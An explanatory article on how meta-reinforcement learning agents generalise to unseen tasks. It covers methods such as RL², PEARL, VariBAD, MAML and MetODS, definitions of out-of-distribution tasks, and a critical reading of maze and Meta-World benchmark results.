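# Generalisation to unseen tasks in meta-reinforcement learning

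## How an agent is trained to learn new tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This takes a great deal of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the leading Atari-playing agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master a game, while a human player had needed two hours.

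Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the learning procedure itself. Researchers train an agent on many related tasks and score how well it does during or after a short period of learning on each one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and training from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. A robot that has practised in many kitchens could learn where the pots are in a new one and start cooking. According to the survey, the approach has two drawbacks. Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which may make the procedure worse on other tasks. Researchers are therefore interested in transferability, the capacity of a learned procedure to keep improving behaviour on tasks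 with properties that were absent from training.

### Tasks, policies and returns

A task is one decision problem. Researchers write it as a Markov decision process, a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, P_0, \gamma, T).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps before the task restarts.

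*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives a small example in which a point on a plane must reach a goal whose position it is not given. The point's state is its coordinates, and its action is a velocity of at most 0.1 along each axis. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. An attempt ends when the point comes within 0.01 of the goal, or after 100 steps. The goal is at a different position in a unit square in each task, so the tasks differ only in the reward function $R$.

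An episode is one such attempt, from starting state to end. The agent acts according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Without discounting, a point that stays half a unit from the goal receives a reward of −0.25 per step, for a return of −25 over a full episode. A point that starts at the same distance and moves straight to the goal has a return of about −0.55 if the goal lies along one axis.

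Ordinary reinforcement learning would find a good policy for one goal position, but that policy would be useless once the goal moved. A method for locating the goal would still work. Each reward gives the distance to the goal, so rewards from any three points not on a line are enough to locate it. An agent that has practised on many goals can learn this method, whereas one that starts from scratch has no way of knowing that the reward gives this distance.

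### The objective and its two loops

A reinforcement learning algorithm can be viewed as a function that takes in the data collected so far and returns a policy. People normally design this function by hand, but in meta-RL it has trainable parameters $\theta$, so that $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data from the current task and $\phi$ is whatever the agent adjusts to suit that task. Running $f_\theta$ on one task is called the inner loop, and the slower process that adjusts $\theta$ across tasks is called the outer loop.

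Meta-training repeats one cycle. The outer loop draws a task from the training distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, lets the inner loop work on it for a trial of $H$ episodes, and then changes $\theta$ so that trials of this sort will earn more. Written out episode by episode, the objective that Beck and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Bigg[\, \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\, G(\tau_k) \mid \mathcal{M}, f_\theta \,\big] \Bigg].$$

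Here $\tau_k$ is episode number $k$ of the trial, counting from zero, and the sum adds up the returns from episode $K$ onwards. The inner expectation averages over chance within the trial and the outer one over tasks. With $K = 0$ every episode counts, so the agent has to earn reward while it is still learning. With a larger $K$ the returns from the first $K$ episodes don't count, so the agent can take risks when exploring in them, as long as it ends up with a good policy.

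During meta-testing, researchers fix $\theta$ and run only the inner loop on held-out tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, say this phase is meant to measure how much the meta-learned knowledge improves learning on each new task. These tasks usually come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as in *METTA*'s (2026) formulation. An "unseen" task in this literature is therefore often a new draw from that distribution, such as a goal position that did not come up in training.

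The agent is never told which task it faces. The textbook solution is for it to hold a belief, which is a probability for every possible task given its experience so far, update that belief by Bayes' rule after each step, and use it to choose actions. The resulting policy is Bayes-optimal, so it explores only as far as doing so is expected to increase reward within the time left. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) notes that the exact belief is generally intractable in complex settings, so practical methods approximate it or do without one.

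### Adapting with fixed weights

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) divides meta-RL methods into context-based and gradient-based ones. A context-based method feeds the agent's history on the current task into a neural network whose weights stay fixed, so the agent learns the task only through what the network computes from that history.

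RL², introduced by Duan et al., is the simplest example. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next as memory. At each step of a new task, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag marking whether the episode has just ended. It uses these to update its hidden state and then computes the probabilities of its next action. When an episode ends, the agent returns to a starting state but keeps its hidden state, which is cleared only when a new task begins.

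The network acquires its ability to learn through training in the outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the return of the whole trial, with $K = 0$. Different tasks call for different actions, so the network must use its history to score well. In one experiment, the agent had to find a target in a random maze, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.04 per step. The maze stayed the same for all episodes of a trial, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and take the shortest route afterwards.

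Duan and colleagues also tested how well RL² learns by training it on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds. On new problems from the training distribution with 10 machines and 100 pulls, it earned an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a leading hand-designed strategy, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so Duan and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the outer loop's training algorithm.

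RL² leaves a single network to work out what the task is and also to solve it. PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, separates the two jobs. It summarises the task in a short vector $z$, and the policy takes $z$ as an extra input. On a new task the agent draws a value of $z$ at random from a prior distribution and acts for a whole episode as if that guess were right. It then adds the recorded transitions to its context $c$. An encoder network turns the context into a new distribution over $z$, the agent draws again, and the cycle repeats. The encoder gives each transition $c_n$ its own Gaussian factor and multiplies them together:

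$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z \mid c_n).$$

The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. This is reasonable because an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify the task when the agent can observe the full state.

Guessing and checking, known as posterior sampling, is most useful when rewards are rare. Rakelly and colleagues tested it on a point agent whose goal lay somewhere on a semicircle and which received reward only within a set radius of the goal. During meta-training, however, they gave the agent an informative reward at every step, because learning from rare rewards would have meant solving many hard tasks from scratch. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average. A variant that replaced the distribution over $z$ with a single best estimate could not solve the task, because it could not try one hypothesis after another.

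Posterior sampling is still inefficient because the agent commits to one guess for an entire episode and may revisit the same places many times. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) instead updates the distribution over the task variable at every step and gives it to the policy, typically as a mean and a variance, so that the policy can respond to how uncertain the agent is. During meta-training, a second network, the decoder, uses the current distribution to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including the part still to come. This training makes the distribution informative about places the agent has not yet visited. At test time the agent runs the encoder and the policy forward, without the decoder.

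In a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal and 15-step episodes, a Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible goal cells in order, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD needs three episodes to reach that level, and posterior sampling needs six.

Algorithm Distillation reaches a similar kind of agent by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and save each complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then train a transformer, the type of sequence model behind today's language models, to predict each action from the history $h$ before it and the current observation $o$:

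$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the recorded histories. Because behaviour improves along each history, predicting the next action well requires the model to predict the improvement too. At test time the transformer starts on a new task with an empty context. It acts, its own steps fill the context, and its later actions get better while its weights stay fixed.

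One of their test beds, Dark Room, is another hidden-goal problem. The agent has 20 steps per episode in a nine-by-nine room, knows its own coordinates, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it stands on the goal. The context had to span two to four episodes for the model to learn near-optimally. A model that imitated only expert behaviour, with no examples of an agent improving, failed to explore or learn in most settings.

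*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies both Algorithm Distillation and RL² as in-context reinforcement learning, but separates them by how the network is trained to do it. Algorithm Distillation uses supervised imitation, while RL² uses reinforcement learning.

### Adapting by changing the weights

Gradient-based methods go on training the network at test time. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from Finn and colleagues. Its policy is an ordinary network without memory, and what meta-training supplies is a good set of starting weights, $\phi_0 = \theta$. On a new task the agent runs the starting policy for a batch of episodes $\mathcal{D}_0$, estimates which change in the weights would raise the return, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction:

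$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0, \pi_{\phi_0}).$$

This is the policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with $\hat{J}$ as the estimated return. The agent can repeat the step as often as its budget allows, but each repetition needs new episodes from the current policy.

The outer loop gathers a second batch $\mathcal{D}_1$ with the adapted policy and moves the starting weights so that the *adapted* policy earns more:

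$$\phi_0 \leftarrow \phi_0 + \beta \nabla_{\phi_0} \sum_{i} \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_1^i, \pi_{\phi_1^i}),$$

where $i$ runs over the sampled tasks and $\beta$ is another step size. In its simplest form this is the general objective with $K = 1$ and $H = 2$. The return of the starting policy does not count, so that policy may be poor at every goal as long as one step makes it good at whichever goal it faces. The calculation differentiates through a gradient step and so involves second derivatives. *Directed-MAML* (2025) describes a common simplification, FOMAML, which replaces them with a cheaper first-order approximation.

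Finn and colleagues trained a policy on the point-agent task to perform well after one update from 20 episodes, and it kept improving when they allowed further updates at test time. The drawback is that the agent can go through 20 episodes of up to 100 steps each before its first update, whereas RL² and VariBAD can change their behaviour at the next step.

Methods that learn an update rule keep only that rule from meta-training and use it to train a newly initialised agent at test time. The agent acts on the new task for a while, the rule uses this experience to update the agent's weights, and the two steps alternate throughout the agent's lifetime. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced one such rule, Learned Policy Gradient, and optimised it for the return an agent achieves at the end of its lifetime. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*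 (2025) is a more recent example. Optimising a rule directly for the final return would require differentiating through every update in the agent's lifetime, which takes too much memory. In practice, the calculation covers a much shorter window of updates, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains.

### Few shots and many shots

Meta-reinforcement learning methods fall into two groups by adaptation budget, meaning how much experience an agent may use on a test task. In the few-shot setting, the agent has a handful of episodes. Beck and colleagues put RL² and MAML in this group, and PEARL and VariBAD also belong there. In the many-shot setting, the agent has hundreds of episodes or more, and the aim is a general-purpose algorithm that uses data more efficiently than a hand-written one. Learned update rules mostly belong to this group, and some of them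 train on a single task, improving the rule while the agent learns. Algorithm Distillation falls between the two because its agent adapts without changing its weights, but Laskin and colleagues let it run for 1,000 episodes in Dark Room.

With a budget of a few episodes, an agent may be able to tell which of many familiar tasks it is facing, but it is unlikely to learn a task from scratch. Beck and colleagues give tasks outside the training distribution as a case where the inner loop may need thousands of episodes.

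### Why tasks usually share states and actions

The objective does not require tasks to resemble one another. Beck and colleagues observe that, in practice, the tasks in a distribution commonly share a state space $\mathcal{S}$ and an action space $\mathcal{A}$ and differ only in their rewards, transitions and starting states. *METTA* and *Directed-MAML* both define tasks this way. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) also holds the transitions fixed, so that only the goal varies. Hoppmann and Scholz follow the convention of a common observation space but note that it is not necessary.

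The reason is largely practical. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and its weights depend on what each of them means. The point agent's policy takes two coordinates and returns two velocities. It has no input for a camera image or the angle of a seventh joint, and if someone swapped the two coordinates, its learned weights would be wrong for the new order. MAML's starting weights and RL²'s recurrent network both have this limitation. The assumption also simplifies inference. VariBAD uses one reward function and one transition function for all tasks, each with the task variable as an additional input, so the agent only has to infer that variable.

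Learned Policy Gradient avoids the restriction because its rule never receives the agent's observations or actions. The rule receives only quantities such as the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, so the same rule can train agents with different inputs and outputs.

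## What transferability means and why it has been called the hardest property

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen, 2022) describes meta-RL as moving an agent through the space of all possible policies. An ideal system would immediately give each task its best policy, but the best policies are not known in advance, and the problem is generally intractable. Meta-RL methods instead improve the policy gradually in the inner loop. This process is random, so the policy after $t$ steps on a task $\mathcal{M}$ is a draw from a distribution $\mu_t^{\theta,\mathcal{M}}$, which depends on the meta-trained parameters $\theta$. The policy flow is the movement of this distribution over time.

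Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen want such a flow to have three properties. Efficiency is how few steps it takes to reach good policies. Capacity is how well the procedure picks up the structure of a task and turns it into a precise policy, and it limits how good the final behaviour can be. Generality has two parts. Generic trainability means that the method can learn to handle diverse kinds of task, from navigation to motor control. Transferability means that the flow keeps improving the policy when the states, actions, transitions or rewards are new, or when the policy itself is unlike any seen in training.

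The point agent has to find a hidden goal in a unit square. It becomes more efficient if it needs three episodes instead of 20, and gains capacity if it stops exactly on the goal instead of near it. The method has generic trainability if it can also train a walking robot. The procedure is transferable if the agent still closes in on a goal five units away after practising only inside the square.

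The paper gives no formula for transferability, but its notation suggests one. The gain from $t$ steps of learning on a task is

$$\Delta_t(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu_t^{\theta,\mathcal{M}}}\big[J(\pi,\mathcal{M})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu_0^{\theta,\mathcal{M}}}\big[J(\pi,\mathcal{M})\big],$$

where $J(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{M}$. A transferable procedure has a positive gain on tasks unlike those in training. This is a low bar, since an ordinary hand-written algorithm would usually clear it given enough time. It therefore matters how large the gain is, and how quickly it comes, compared with learning from scratch.

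Chalvidal and colleagues write that generality "remains the hardest for current meta-RL approaches". This claim covers generality as a whole, including generic trainability as well as transferability.

### How transferability differs from related properties

In-distribution generalisation is success on the usual kind of held-out task. *Meta-DT* (2024) notes that in most studies the goals of these tasks lie within the range of the training goals. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) measures generalisation error in meta-RL as the average return on the sampled training tasks minus the expected return on tasks from a target distribution. If the target is the training distribution, the error shows how far the procedure has overfitted to the sampled tasks. Otherwise, it also includes the effect of the mismatch between the two distributions.

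Zero-shot generalisation overlaps with transferability. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define zero-shot generalisation as performance on new tasks without extra training on them or data from them. They score the policy within a single episode, but a policy with memory may adapt during that episode. RL² therefore qualifies in its first episode on a new task, while MAML does not, because it first gathers a batch of episodes. A zero-shot policy also doesn't have to learn anything from the new task. For example, if only the colour of the walls changes, a policy that ignores colour will still do well.

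In ordinary transfer by fine-tuning, an agent trains on one task and then continues on another with the same hand-written algorithm, carrying over its policy or the features inside it. Beck and colleagues use their robot cook to contrast this with meta-RL. Someone could train the robot in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the next, but nothing in the first stage would prepare it for the second. MAML differs only slightly from this, because only its starting weights come from meta-training. If MAML improves on a distant task, the improvement may come entirely from the hand-written policy gradient.

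A robust policy keeps working when conditions change, whether or not it learns. A robot with a cautious gait might cross ice safely on its first attempt and do no better on its hundredth. Its return would be high, but its gain from learning would be zero. A single score after adaptation can't distinguish robustness from transferability, so researchers have to report performance before and after learning.

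### When a task is out of distribution

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the formal test. A task $\mathcal{M}$ is out of distribution if

$$p_{\text{train}}(\mathcal{M}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{test}}(\mathcal{M}) > 0.$$

Where tasks vary continuously, as goal positions do, every single task has probability zero, and $p$ stands for probability density instead.

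The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs forwards or backwards, shows how wide a range of tasks this definition covers. In the version that *Meta-Learning with a Geometry-Adaptive Preconditioner* (2023) uses, each task has a target speed drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the robot's speed and the target, and an episode lasts 200 steps. A target of 2.01 is out of distribution, but a robot that treats it as 2 loses only 0.01 per step, or 2 points over an episode, which hardly matters. A target of −1, which means running backwards, is also out of distribution. A robot that runs forwards at 2 then loses 600 points, and one that stands still loses 200. Standing still gives a reward of −1 per step whether the target is 1 or −1, so the robot has to move to tell them apart, and then produce a gait it has never practised.

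A measure of distance between tasks can grade such cases. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, compare two tasks on the same recorded states and actions $D$:

$$d(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{M}_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\, |R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\big(P_i(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average difference in reward. The second is the difference in transitions, where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions and $\eta$ sets its weight. In the speed tasks the transitions are identical, so only the first term matters. If the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the target 2.01 is 0.01 from its nearest training task and the target −1 is 1 from its nearest. The measure doesn't account for how much behaviour has to change, so a target of 3 is also at distance 1, although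 a robot that can run at 2 is probably closer to running at 3 than to running backwards.

Researchers also distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. For Kirk and colleagues, a test task interpolates if its properties lie within the range seen in training and extrapolates if they lie outside it. They place new combinations of familiar values between the two. An interpolating task can still be out of distribution, such as a target speed of 1.5 for an agent trained only on speeds from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), out-of-distribution performance stayed relatively close to in-distribution performance when the new tasks interpolated, and fell further behind when they extrapolated.

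Some tests are hard to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. *Meta-DT* trains a four-legged robot to run in directions from 0 to $1.5\pi$ and tests it on the remaining quarter of the circle, which it describes as outside the training range. But directions wrap round, so the missing quarter has training directions on both sides. ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks from *Meta-World* (2019), is harder still to classify. Its ten training tasks and five test tasks are different activities, yet *Meta-World* defines meta-RL as assuming that both come from one distribution. The test tasks are in-distribution if that distribution is "robot-arm tasks in general", of which ten training tasks are a very small sample, but out-of-distribution if it is only the ten training activities. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for any benchmark with a limited set of distinct, hand-designed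 tasks.

### MetODS, a network that rewrites its own weights

Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen built MetODS (Meta-Optimized Dynamical Synapses) with the three properties in mind. They took inspiration from synaptic plasticity, the way connections between nerve cells change with use. MetODS has one layer whose weights $\mathbf{W}$ change at every step and are its only memory, whereas RL² keeps its weights fixed and stores information about a task in its hidden state.

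At each step, a small network turns the current state, the previous action and the previous reward into a vector of activations $\mathbf{v}$. The model then applies two operations:

$$\text{read: } \sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}), \qquad \text{write: } \boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot (\mathbf{v} \otimes \mathbf{v}).$$

To read, the layer passes the activations through its weights and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, which retrieves what it has stored about similar situations. To write, it computes a change to each weight from the product of the activations of the two units that the weight connects. This is a Hebbian rule, based on the idea that neurons that are active together strengthen their connection. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ holds a separate learned coefficient for every connection, so some connections can change more than others.

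MetODS repeats the pair of operations $S$ times before it acts. Each repetition mixes the new activations and weights with all the earlier ones, in learned proportions. The final activations determine the action, and the final weights carry over to the next step. Since each update depends on the current weights, the agent's experience can alter how it learns from later experience. The outer loop trains the coefficients, the mixing proportions, and the input and output networks, which all stay fixed at test time. MetODS needs more memory than a recurrent hidden state of the same width, because a layer of $N$ units stores about $N^2$ weights instead of $N$ numbers.

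MetODS solved the Harlow task, a test from animal psychology, with a layer of only 20 units. The agent sees two objects five times in a row, with their positions shuffled. One object gives a reward and the other a penalty, and the agent has to learn from its first choice which to pick from then on. MetODS also adapted within a few steps when a four-legged robot had to discover which direction earned reward. These experiments test efficiency on new tasks drawn from the training distribution.

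### What the larger mazes measure

To test capacity, Chalvidal and colleagues used random mazes. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it and has 100 steps to collect reward from an invisible target, which gives 10 points per visit. After each visit the agent moves to a random place but the target stays put, so remembering the way helps it collect more reward. On new 8×8 mazes, the size used in training, MetODS first reached the target after 14.7 steps on average and RL² after 16.2. MAML took 64.3, counting 100 for episodes in which it never reached the target, but it had to make a gradient update every 20 steps within a single episode, whereas it was designed to update on batches of whole episodes.

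They then put the same agents in 10×10 mazes. These are out of distribution under the formal test, because training never produced a maze of that size. Each small block of cells looks familiar, but the agents have more ground to search and more to remember. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rewards.

| Agent | Reward, 8×8 | Reward, 10×10 | Share retained | Share retained above random |
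|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8 | 3.7 | 97% | – |
| MAML | 14.95 | 5.8 | 39% | 19% |
| RL² | 77.7 | 28.1 | 36% | 33% |
| MetODS | 86.5 | 34.9 | 40% | 38% |

All three trained agents lost about 60% of their reward or slightly more. Measured by the share of reward retained, however, the random agent comes out far ahead, because it had no learned performance to lose. Kirk and colleagues warn of the same problem with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, which is close to zero for a random policy. Subtracting the random agent's reward helps a little. By that measure, MAML kept less than a fifth of its advantage over chance, while MetODS kept more than a third and RL² about a third.

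A larger problem is that 10×10 mazes are harder than 8×8 mazes. They have 100 cells instead of 64 and longer routes, but the agent still has only 100 steps, so even an agent with a flawless learning procedure would collect less reward. The supplement to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* shows this with results for other sizes. On 6×6 mazes, also absent from training, MetODS earned 169.1 and RL² earned 149.3. On 8×8 mazes, they earned 87.3 and 72.1 in the supplement's figures, which differ slightly from those in the main table. By this measure, they retained 194% and 207% of their reward on the smaller mazes, which can only mean that small mazes are easier.

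The rate of decline is somewhat more informative. MetODS's reward fell by 48% from 6×6 to 8×8 mazes, then by 60% from 8×8 to 10×10 and again from 10×10 to 12×12. The steeper fall beyond the training size may indicate failed transfer. It may also come from the fixed episode length, because searching a large maze uses up most of the 100 steps and leaves little time for return visits.

Measuring how much transferred would require the score of an agent trained on 10×10 mazes from the start, which the paper doesn't report. MetODS's 34.9 points would mean nearly complete transfer if that agent earned 40, but less than half if it earned 80. The paper does support a comparison between methods, since all of them faced mazes of the same size. MetODS's lead over RL² was 21% at the training size and 25% in 12×12 mazes, although the 25% lead was 2.8 points, or about a quarter of the reward for one visit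 to the target.

### The frozen joint and the robot arm

In the first of two further experiments on generality, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen disabled one joint of a trained robot, either a back leg of the four-legged robot or the front foot of the half-cheetah, by always sending it a zero. The states and actions keep their form, but one of the actions no longer has any effect, so the transitions are new. MetODS kept a larger proportion of its performance than the other methods did.

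The result could reflect transferability, if MetODS learned during the episode to walk without the joint, or robustness, if its gait relied less on the joint to begin with. Repeating the test with the changing weights frozen after the joint fails would help distinguish the two. If performance were worse than in the original test, the continued updates must have been helping.

The second experiment used ML10, where every method had only modest success on the test tasks. Chalvidal and colleagues conjecture that the methods lack any built-in tendency to share knowledge between tasks or to explore systematically. But they could train for only 10 million steps per run, compared with 300 million in the benchmark's original results, and MetODS's test performance was still rising when training ended. Results on held-out tasks have also improved since then. *METTA* reports a lead of up to about 40%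 in success rate over earlier methods on Meta-World.

### The premises behind "hardest"

None of these experiments ranks the properties by difficulty, and the sentence about generality appears before them in the paper, as part of the definition. Applied to transferability, it needs three premises:

1. Meta-RL methods already largely achieve efficiency, capacity and generic trainability.
2. Their performance falls on unseen tasks.
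3. The learned procedure is responsible for the fall, and the difficulty of the test or a short training run is not.

The evidence that the other properties are largely achieved comes mostly from small problems. VariBAD quickly finds the hidden goal in a small grid, and MetODS finds the target in 96.6% of 8×8 mazes. But RL² fell short of the Gittins index on the larger bandit problem. Beck and colleagues conclude that few-shot methods have succeeded mainly on narrow task distributions and still fail on many broader benchmarks. This is a failure of generic trainability, the other half of generality, and it could be as hard to fix as poor transferability.

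Efficiency, capacity and transferability also have no common scale, so a ranking would have to measure each against its own upper limit. For efficiency, that limit is the performance of the Bayes-optimal agent, and for capacity it is that of a specialist trained on the one task. Measuring generic trainability requires success rates on the training tasks, across many kinds of task. Testing an agent for transfer reveals little if it hasn't mastered its training tasks.

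*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) also states that meta-trained agents lose much of their benefit on tasks too far from the training set. The distance at which this happens varies, as the small losses on interpolating tasks show. A good test would compare the same agent, with the same adaptation budget, on held-out tasks inside and outside the training distribution. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a navigation problem with wind. Training goals lie in three quadrants of the plane, and the agent is tested separately on new tasks in those quadrants and on tasks with goals in the fourth. Learning curves would also be needed, because an agent that scores lower on one set of tasks may still have improved substantially from a worse start.

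The hardest of the three premises to support is that the learned procedure caused the fall in performance. Novel tasks are often also harder, as in the mazes, and performance can drop on hard tasks even within the training range. In *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (2022), MAML trained on half-cheetah speeds from 0 to 3 already had a negative score at 2.75, so a poor score at 3.5 would be weak evidence of a failure to transfer.

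One remedy is to compare the agent with another that learns the same test task from scratch. Xiong and colleagues do so with a score named after consistency, the theoretical property of eventually solving any task:

$$c = \frac{R_{\text{meta}} - R_0}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_0}.$$

$R_0$ is the return of an untrained network. $R_{\text{meta}}$ and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ are the returns that the meta-trained agent and an agent trained from scratch reach on the test task within a given budget. A hard task lowers both, so a score near 1 means that the meta-trained agent does about as well as the agent trained from scratch, even if both returns are low, and a score near 0 means that it has learned almost nothing. The score measures only the return reached, so Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues also compare how long each agent takes to reach it.

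To rule out short training, researchers need a different experiment that repeats the test after increasing amounts of meta-training. If returns on the training tasks keep rising while those on unseen tasks level off, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help. If both are still rising, as MetODS's test results on ML10 were at 10 million steps, the experiment ended too early to tell.

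## New kinds of task: the Meta-World tests

Some unseen tasks differ from the training tasks only in a number, such as running speed or maze size. Others are of a new kind, such as pulling a lever when the agent has practised only on doors and drawers. Researchers mostly test generalisation to new kinds of task with *Meta-World*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm at a table performs 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening windows, pressing buttons, inserting pegs and closing drawers.

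### Fifty families of tasks

Each skill is a family of tasks, because the simulator can put the objects and the goal in different places. Variation within a family is parametric, meaning that a few continuous numbers describe it. For example, a puck's coordinates specify any task in which the arm has to reach the puck. Differences between families, such as between reaching a puck and opening a window, are non-parametric. Even if the families are numbered from 1 to 50, no task lies halfway between families 3 and 4, so an agent cannot interpolate between them.

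Task families still overlap. For some positions of the drawer and the block, closing a drawer is almost the same task as pushing a block. The designers varied object positions in every family partly to create such overlaps and partly so that an agent could not memorise, for example, that any object in a particular spot is a door.

The benchmark has three settings for meta-RL:

- ML1 uses a single family. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of object and goal, and meta-testing uses 50 others. The agent does not observe the goal position, so it has to find the goal by trial and error.
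- ML10 has ten training families and five held-out ones: door-close, drawer-open, lever-pull, shelf-place and sweep-into.
- ML45 has 45 training families and a different five held out: bin-picking, box-close, door-lock, door-unlock and hand-insert.

In ML10 and ML45, the agent receives no label for the task family it faces. The designers chose the training families to resemble the held-out ones in structure, so both settings test transfer to related skills and provide little evidence about transfer to unrelated ones.

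Rewards are hard to compare across families, so the benchmark measures success instead. An attempt typically succeeds if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm. The designers checked that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve each of the 50 families separately, so a score of zero on a held-out family doesn't mean the arm can't perform the skill.

### The early scores, and why they are maxima

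The benchmark first appeared in 2019. The figures below come from the 2021 revision of the paper and are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | ML10, training | ML10, held-out | ML45, training | ML45, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

The paper's text swaps MAML's and RL²'s scores on the held-out ML10 tasks, but its table and bar chart both show the values given here.

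RL² mastered most of the ten training families, but its success rate fell by more than half on the new ones. On ML45, MAML's success rate barely fell, and PEARL did better on the unseen families than on the training families. The five held-out families were probably easier for PEARL, on average, than the 45 training families. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects both failed transfer and differences in difficulty.

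Much of the difficulty also lies in learning many skills in one network, even without transfer to new families. In a separate experiment, *Meta-World* trained agents that received a label for the current family and tested them only on families they had trained on. The best method succeeded on 68.3% of attempts with ten families and 38.5% with 50.

All these figures are maximum success rates, meaning the best rate recorded for each family during the run, which can be well above the rate at the end. Taking the maximum of a noisy measurement inflates it. Suppose an agent succeeds at one attempt in ten throughout training, and researchers evaluate it 20 times on ten attempts each. Its best evaluation will show about three successes on average, or 30%. The peaks for different families may also come at different times, in which case no single version of the agent achieved their average. Picking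 the peak on held-out families is a further problem because it uses the test results to choose when to stop training. The maxima show roughly what these methods could reach at their best, but they are too high as estimates of how a finished agent would do on a new skill.

### Two reward functions under one name

*Meta-World+* (2025) found that published Meta-World scores did not all refer to the same tasks, because the maintainers had replaced the benchmark's reward functions without documenting the change. The first version, V1, adapted the reward for picking up and placing an object to every other skill. In the pick-and-place family, V1 rewards start slightly below zero and rise to about 1,200 per step when the arm succeeds, while rewards in the second version, V2, run from 0 to 10. The 2019 results used V1 and the 2021 results used V2, and later papers compared scores across the two versions.

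*Meta-World+* reran MAML and RL² with both versions. Each agent had ten episodes to adapt to a test task, followed by three scored episodes for each goal position. The comparison used ten seeds and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that an unusually good or bad run has little influence.

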